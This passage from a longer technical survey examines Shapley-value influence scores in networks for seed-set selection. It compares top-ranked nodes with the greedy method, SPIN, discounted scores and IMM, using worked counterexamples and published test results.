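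The new theory describes a process by the probability of each possible sequence of active sets. It uses layered graphs in place of critical sets. In a layered graph, every node in a layer has an edge to every node in the next layer, transmission is certain, and nodes outside the layers have no edges. Chen and colleagues prove that every process is a weighted sum of processes on layered graphs, again with some negative weights. A measure that satisfies the Bayesian axiom is therefore determined by its values on these graphs.

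This makes the bargaining axiom unnecessary. In the coin-toss example, A's Shapley score on ordinary graphs is 1/2 if only one node can activate it and 1/3 if either of two can. Running the same argument backwards from these scores gives A the disputed 2/3 when it needs both nodes. But this doesn't settle whether equal splits are right, because the argument already assumes them on ordinary graphs by using the Shapley value there.

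The theorem also implies that a distance-based Shapley score has only one extension to random spreading under the principle axioms. The same is true of distance-based measures that ignore groups. For instance, extending the number of nodes reachable from v gives individual influence. Analysts can use the theorem to extend a measure they have chosen, but not to choose between individual influence and the Shapley score.

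In later work on scoring groups, Becker and colleagues accept that individual influence suits a node acting alone and that the Shapley score suits a node joining a group. Chen and colleagues leave open how to treat betweenness and PageRank, which depend on more than the distances from a single node. They also ask which axioms would characterise a measure that had to cover only submodular processes, or only those in the triggering model. An answer would matter in practice because most analysts use cascades or linear thresholds, and neither model can produce a critical set of two or more nodes.

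## Using the ranking to choose a group of seeds

A company with q free samples to give away wants to choose the q people who will together reach the most others, a task called seed-set selection. Giving the samples to the q people with the highest Shapley scores can waste most of them, because those people may all reach the same others. A node's score measures what it adds to a random coalition, not what it adds to the other high scorers.

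In the six-node graph, the two highest-ranked nodes are not the best pair to seed. In the cascade game under the degree rule, A and B have the highest scores, 1.535 and 1.233. Seeding both activates a1 and a2 for certain and C and D with probability 5/8 each, for an average total of 5.25 active nodes. Seeding A and C also activates a1 and a2 for certain, and it activates B with probability 17/27 and D with probability 23/36, for an average total of 5.27, even though C scores only 0.956. A may activate B anyway, so seeding B as well is partly redundant.

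### Picking one seed at a time

The greedy method avoids this redundancy by re-evaluating the nodes after every pick. It starts with the node that reaches the most others on its own, then repeatedly adds the node that most increases the worth of the chosen set. In the example, it picks A first. B would then add 1.5 nodes, C or D would add 1.52, and a1 or a2 would add nothing, so the second pick is C or D.

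If the worth function is monotone and submodular, the greedy set is worth at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as much as the best set of the same size. Suri and Narahari quote this theorem from Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978). To prove it, let OPT be the worth of the best set of q nodes, and let S be the set chosen so far.

1. Adding all q of the best nodes to S would raise its worth to at least OPT, because the function is monotone.
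2. By submodularity, the gains from adding those nodes separately sum to at least the gain from adding them together. At least one of them therefore adds (OPT − v(S))/q or more.
3. The greedy method picks a node that adds at least as much, so each pick closes at least 1/q of the remaining gap.
4. After q picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/q)^q times OPT, which is always less than OPT/e.

For three seeds the remaining gap is at most 8/27 of OPT, so the greedy set achieves at least 70%.

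Finding the best set exactly is much harder. Suri and Narahari prove that this is NP-hard even in the one-step game, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. According to Dharmawan and colleagues, Feige (1998) showed that no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best set's value unless P = NP. In a cascade, the greedy method must also estimate each gain by sampling, which lowers its guarantee to 1 − 1/e − ε, where more sampling can make ε as small as desired.

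The greedy method can miss the best set because it picks each node without considering later picks. On a path of six nodes in the one-step game, each of the four inner nodes covers three nodes, so the greedy method could pick any of them first. If it picks the third node, the best second pick brings the total to only five. The Shapley ranking selects the second and fifth nodes, which have the highest scores (1.167 each, against 1 for the third and fourth) and together cover all six.

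### The guarantee for top scorers

Suri and Narahari conjectured that each node taken from the top of their Shapley ranking adds at least 1 − ε times as much as the best available node would. If so, a known extension of the greedy theorem would guarantee at least 1 − 1/e − ε′ of the best possible worth, where ε′ depends on ε. They did not prove the conjecture and left a more formal study of the guarantee to future work.

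The nodes with the highest Shapley values do not have an approximation guarantee of 1 − 1/e, even in the one-step game. Dharmawan and colleagues nevertheless write that Suri and Narahari "crucially demonstrated" this guarantee, and extend it to the distance and threshold games on the grounds that both remain submodular, although the threshold game is not submodular.

A network with 43 nodes is a counterexample. Three hubs are each connected to the same 20 leaves, which have no other edges. The other 20 nodes form two separate stars, each with a centre and nine leaves.

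| Node | One-step score | Nodes covered alone |
|---|---|---|
| Each hub | 1/21 + 20/4 = 5.05 | 21 |
| Each star centre | 1/10 + 9/2 = 4.6 | 10 |
| Each star leaf | 1/2 + 1/10 = 0.6 | 2 |
| Each shared leaf | 1/4 + 3/21 = 0.39 | 4 |

The three hubs have the highest scores, but together they cover only 23 nodes, namely themselves and the 20 leaves they share. One hub and the two star centres cover 41, so the top scorers achieve 56% of the best possible coverage, which is below 63%. The conjecture already fails at the second pick, when another hub adds one node and a star centre would add ten.

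The greedy method chooses one hub and then both centres, which is the best set. The ranking does worse on a larger version of the network. With 2,000 shared leaves and 999 leaves in each star, the hubs still score slightly higher than the centres, but choosing the hubs achieves only about 50% of the best coverage.

### Spreading the picks

Dhamal, Meghlan and Narahari (2014) argue in *Cooperative Game Theoretic Solution Concepts for top-k Problems* that whether a node belongs in the seed set depends on which other nodes are in it. A single list of scores cannot express this, so an analyst has to process the list further. The best-known method is SPIN ("ShaPley value-based Influential Nodes"), which Narayanam and Narahari (2011) introduced in *A Shapley Value-Based Approach to Discover Influential Nodes in Social Networks*.

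1. Estimate the Shapley scores from random orders and sort the nodes by score.
2. Choose the node at the top of the list.
3. Go down the list and choose each node that has no neighbour among those already chosen.
4. If the list runs out before there are q seeds, return to the top and take the skipped nodes in order.

In the six-node cascade, SPIN chooses A, skips B because it is A's neighbour, and then chooses C or D. Either choice gives the best possible pair. For a third seed, it returns to B because every remaining node is a neighbour of one already chosen.

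However, SPIN does not help with the three hubs. It chooses all three because no edge joins one hub to another, even though they share all their leaves. If edges joined them, it would choose one hub and both star centres.

The discounted score of Adamczewski and colleagues accounts for shared neighbours directly. It starts from the one-step score but omits the term for a node's own activation, so a node's initial score is the sum of 1/(1 + deg(u)) over its neighbours u.

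1. Choose the node with the highest score.
2. Remove it and its neighbours from the network, treating them all as already informed.
3. For each remaining node, subtract 1/(1 + deg(u)) for every neighbour u that was removed, using the original degrees.
4. Repeat until there are q seeds.

On the network of hubs and stars, the hubs start with 5 and the star centres with 4.5. Choosing one hub removes all 20 shared leaves, so the other two hubs fall to 0. The next two picks are the star centres, which gives the best set.

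But removing a chosen node's neighbours can also rule out good seeds. Suppose an edge joins two hubs, each with 50 leaves of its own. The best pair of seeds in the one-step game is the two hubs, which cover all 102 nodes. After choosing one hub, both SPIN and the discounted score rule out the second because it is a neighbour of the first. They then choose one of the second hub's leaves, so the two seeds cover 53 nodes.

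Dhamal and colleagues suggest several less strict rules. One skips a neighbour only if the edge to it is strong enough, and another only if that edge is among the stronger half of the chosen node's edges. For cascades, they also propose multiplying a node's score by 1 − p after choosing a neighbour that would activate it with probability p. In the six-node cascade, choosing A lowers B's score from 1.233 to 0.822, which puts B behind C and D.

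They also combine the Shapley value with the greedy method. After each pick, they define a new game in which a coalition is worth only what it would add to the seeds already chosen, and recompute the scores. If the scores are estimated by sampling, this means using only orders that begin with the chosen seeds. The running time is roughly q times that of a single ranking. They suggest saving time by sampling fewer orders for the later picks, because a good first seed matters more than a good second one.

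The table compares the methods on the two networks above, in the one-step game.

| Method | Hubs and stars, 3 seeds | Two linked hubs, 2 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Shapley scores | 23 | 102 |
| SPIN | 23 | 53 |
| Discounted score | 41 | 53 |
| Shapley scores recomputed after each pick | 41 | 102 |
| Greedy | 41 | 102 |

Dhamal and colleagues report no test results for their rules. Recomputing the scores looks the most reliable on these two networks, but it depends on a good first pick.

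### Few seeds, but all sizes of coalition

The node with the highest Shapley value can be a bad first seed. For example, a network might consist of a three-node path x–y–z and a separate group of 100 nodes with an edge between every pair. In the one-step game, y scores 4/3 and each member of the group scores 1. A company with one free sample would reach three people if it followed the Shapley ranking, but 100 if it gave the sample to anyone in the group.

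With three such paths, three such groups and three seeds, the top-ranked nodes are the middle nodes of the paths, which together cover nine nodes. Choosing one member from each group would cover 300. SPIN, the discounted score and recomputed Shapley scores all give the same seeds as the plain ranking, because the middle nodes have no neighbours or leaves in common. With larger groups, these seeds achieve an even smaller share of the best coverage, so none of these methods can guarantee any fixed percentage of it.

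The same construction disproves the claim for the threshold game. When activation requires two neighbours, the ends of a three-node path have the highest scores, 1.167 each, but together they cover only three nodes, while any two members of a group cover all 100 of its nodes.

The Shapley value is a poor match for a campaign with few seeds because it weights all coalition sizes equally. A campaign with 50 seeds in a network of 10,000 nodes adds each seed to a coalition of 0 to 49 earlier seeds, and these sizes carry only 0.5% of the weight.

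Semivalues allow other weightings of the coalition sizes:

φ(i) = Σ β(c) × (i's average marginal contribution to coalitions of size c), summed over c from 0 to n − 1

The weights β(c) sum to 1. Szczepański gives the two best-known choices. The Shapley value uses β(c) = 1/n, and the Banzhaf index uses the fraction of coalitions of the other nodes that have size c.

The Banzhaf index is an even worse match for a small campaign, because most coalitions contain about half of the nodes. With 10,000 nodes, about 95% of its weight falls on coalitions of between 4,900 and 5,100 nodes. In the example with the path and the group, it gives y 1.25 and each member of the group almost 0. It happens to solve the problem of the three hubs, giving them 2.5 each and the star centres 4.5, because shared leaves lower a node's score more than they do under the Shapley value, but this is no reason to expect it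 to produce good seed sets in general.

A better match for q seeds is to average only over coalitions of 0 to q − 1 nodes, all sizes having equal weight. This is easy to compute in the one-step game. Node v gets credit for a node u in its group if the coalition contains none of the group's other deg(u) members, and for a random coalition of size c this has probability

C(n − 1 − deg(u), c) / C(n − 1, c)

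where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For three seeds in the network with three paths and three groups, each member of a group now scores 71.3 and the middle node of each path just under 3.

However, the 300 group members all tie, so the top three could come from the same group and cover only 100 nodes. The three hubs also still rank first in their network, scoring 19.2 each on this average against 9.6 for the star centres, so the top three again cover 23 nodes. The hubs score highly because a small random coalition rarely contains another hub, but the top three are all hubs. Restricting the average therefore corrects the coalition sizes but does not account for the overlap between the seeds.

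Putting all the weight on the empty coalition and recomputing the scores after each pick corrects both problems. This is the greedy method, because a node's score is then what it would add to the seeds already chosen.

Averaging over other coalitions is more useful when someone else chooses the other members. Tarkowski and colleagues give an example with a delivery network of nine nodes, two of which hide infiltrators who can intercept parcels. A team can clear one of the two and wants to free as many delivery routes as possible from interception. Exactly one other node remains compromised, so the relevant average is over coalitions of size 1. Nodes a and b lie on the most routes, 44 each, but node c ranks first on this average because its routes overlap less with those of other nodes.

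Averaging can also help when returns increase. Suppose two hubs share 100 leaves, activation requires two neighbours, and the network also has one isolated node. Every possible first seed adds only itself, so the greedy method cannot distinguish between them. If it starts with the isolated node, only two nodes are active after two picks. The Shapley scores are 16.7 for each hub, 1 for the isolated node and 0.69 for each leaf, so choosing the two highest-ranked nodes selects both hubs and activates 102 nodes. Suri and Narahari gave this kind of generality as a reason for using the Shapley value, and the example supports them but does not provide a guarantee.

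When the other seeds are unknown, Becker and colleagues' group score accounts for overlap among the seeds being added. But finding the group of q seeds with the highest score is much harder than ordinary seed-set selection.

The group's score is not submodular, which is part of the difficulty. If three nodes could activate the root of a reverse reachable set, a group gets 1/3 of the credit for containing one of them, 1/2 for containing two and all of it for containing three. The third node adds 1/2, three times the 1/6 that the second adds.

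Becker and colleagues prove that a greedy algorithm for choosing q seeds achieves at least (1 − 1/e)/q − ε of the best score. This guarantee is about 21% for three seeds but only 1.3% for 50. They also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than a fraction that shrinks as a power of the number of nodes. This result assumes the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which certain logic problems take exponential time even to solve approximately.

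### Tests on real and random networks

Worst cases may be rare in practice, so the ranking is also worth testing on other networks. The most informative tests compare it with the greedy method, but some published tests do not. Suri and Narahari chose between 5 and 90 researchers from their network of 8,361 physicists and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Seeds chosen by the Shapley ranking reached more co-authors than the researchers with the highest degrees did, but Suri and Narahari did not run the greedy method.

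Dharmawan and colleagues compared the top three scorers with the best possible three, which they found by trying every combination. They used random graphs of 50 to 100 nodes in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.05.

| Game | Average share of the best coverage | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Distance, r = 2 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Threshold, k = 2 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

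They take these results as confirmation of the guarantee, but it has to hold for every network, and random graphs like these rarely contain several hubs with the same neighbours. The threshold results may also be affected by the misprinted formula if their code contains it. On these graphs, choosing the highest-degree nodes did about as well in the one-step game.

The differences were much larger on real networks. The next table gives the number of seeds needed to cover half of each network in the one-step game.

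| Network | Highest Shapley scores | Highest degrees |
|---|---|---|
| European roads | 134 | 233 |
| Facebook pages for TV shows | 134 | 286 |
| Cora citations | 99 | 496 |

On Cora, the Shapley ranking needed 99 seeds, a fifth as many as the degree ranking. This is good evidence that correcting for overlap in the scores helps, even without further processing of the list. But without a greedy baseline, it is unclear whether 99 is close to the minimum.

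One result on the road network suggests that overlap still matters. With about 600 seeds, coverage briefly fell as the cut-off distance increased. A fixed set of seeds never covers fewer nodes when the cut-off is longer, so the ranking must have chosen a worse set. Dharmawan and colleagues attribute the fall to rankings made for a shorter cut-off. If they computed a new ranking for each cut-off, overlap between the top scorers is a likelier explanation.

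SPIN's tests include the greedy method. Narayanam shows the number of active nodes on a network of 15 nodes, where the four highest-scoring nodes are close together.

| Seeds | Greedy | SPIN | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| 7 | 15 | 15 | 13 |

SPIN did worse than the greedy method only with two seeds. When seeds were chosen by degree, it took 14 to activate the whole network. The larger tests used artificial networks of 500 nodes and real ones ranging from 198 nodes (Jazz) to 10,748 (high-energy physics).

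The 2011 paper covers four artificial and six real networks, including Celegans and a network of political books. Narayanam and Narahari also use SPIN for the reverse problem of finding the smallest set of seeds that reaches a given percentage of the network. They report that SPIN outperforms existing algorithms in "generality or computational complexity or both". This claim concerns where the method applies and how fast it runs, not whether SPIN finds better seeds than the greedy method.

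Adamczewski and colleagues considered the evidence for SPIN very preliminary, partly because SPIN relies on estimated scores and, according to a study they cite, does not scale beyond about 15,000 nodes. They chose seed sets containing 2% to 30% of each network's nodes and simulated the spread under the independent cascade and linear threshold models. The strongest competing method was LDAG, a greedy method that approximates the influence on each node by building a small network without cycles around it. They also replaced LDAG's greedy step with a ranking of nodes by the sum of their Shapley scores across the small networks.

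Greedy LDAG was the most consistent method across all data sets and seed-set sizes, and in both models. In the cascade model, the Shapley version of LDAG did about as well as CELF++, an accelerated greedy method. CELF++ was slightly ahead for small seed sets and slightly behind for large ones.

The discounted score and the plain one-step score performed similarly in the cascade model, but the discounted score was slightly better in the linear threshold model. On networks with thousands of nodes, only greedy LDAG beat the discounted score and the Shapley version of LDAG. The Shapley version has the practical advantage that separate computers can score the small networks independently and add up the results. Adamczewski and colleagues also tried the Banzhaf index but report no separate results for it.

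Chen and Teng ran the largest comparison, choosing 50 seeds and averaging over 10,000 simulated cascades. They compared the nodes with the highest Shapley scores, those with the highest individual influence, those with the highest degree, and the seeds chosen by IMM, a greedy method that also uses reverse reachable sets. IMM picks the node that appears in the most sets, discards those sets, and repeats, so a node that could activate only the same roots as an earlier seed is not counted for them again.

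On Flixster, with probabilities learned from ratings, the seeds with the highest Shapley values activated 8.3% more users on average than the seeds with the highest individual influence. Both did much better than seeds chosen by degree. Chen and Teng suggest that the Shapley value did better because it reflects marginal influence, which is more relevant to choosing a group of seeds.

On the DBLP co-author network with PageRank-based probabilities, the first Shapley seed activated about 77,000 authors, while the first seed chosen by any of the other three methods activated about 95,000. The Shapley ranking needed four seeds to catch up. IMM's full set of 50 seeds activated only about 95,900, so on this network the first seed accounted for nearly all of the spread, and a score designed for groups was a poor way to choose it.

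Across the four tests, both rankings came reasonably close to IMM, but IMM was noticeably better in some. Running IMM was also much faster than computing the Shapley scores.

| Network and probabilities | IMM | Shapley scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flixster, learned | 0.62 s | 24.8 s | 40 |
| DBLP, degree rule | 18 s | 838 s | 46 |
| LiveJournal, degree rule | 55 s | 8,296 s | 151 |
| DBLP, PageRank-based | 337 s | 594,752 s | 1,767 |

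IMM needs fewer reverse reachable sets than the Shapley algorithm because it estimates the reach of a whole group, which is much larger than the individual node scores that the Shapley algorithm estimates. An analyst who wants only a set of seeds for a cascade therefore has little reason to compute Shapley scores first.
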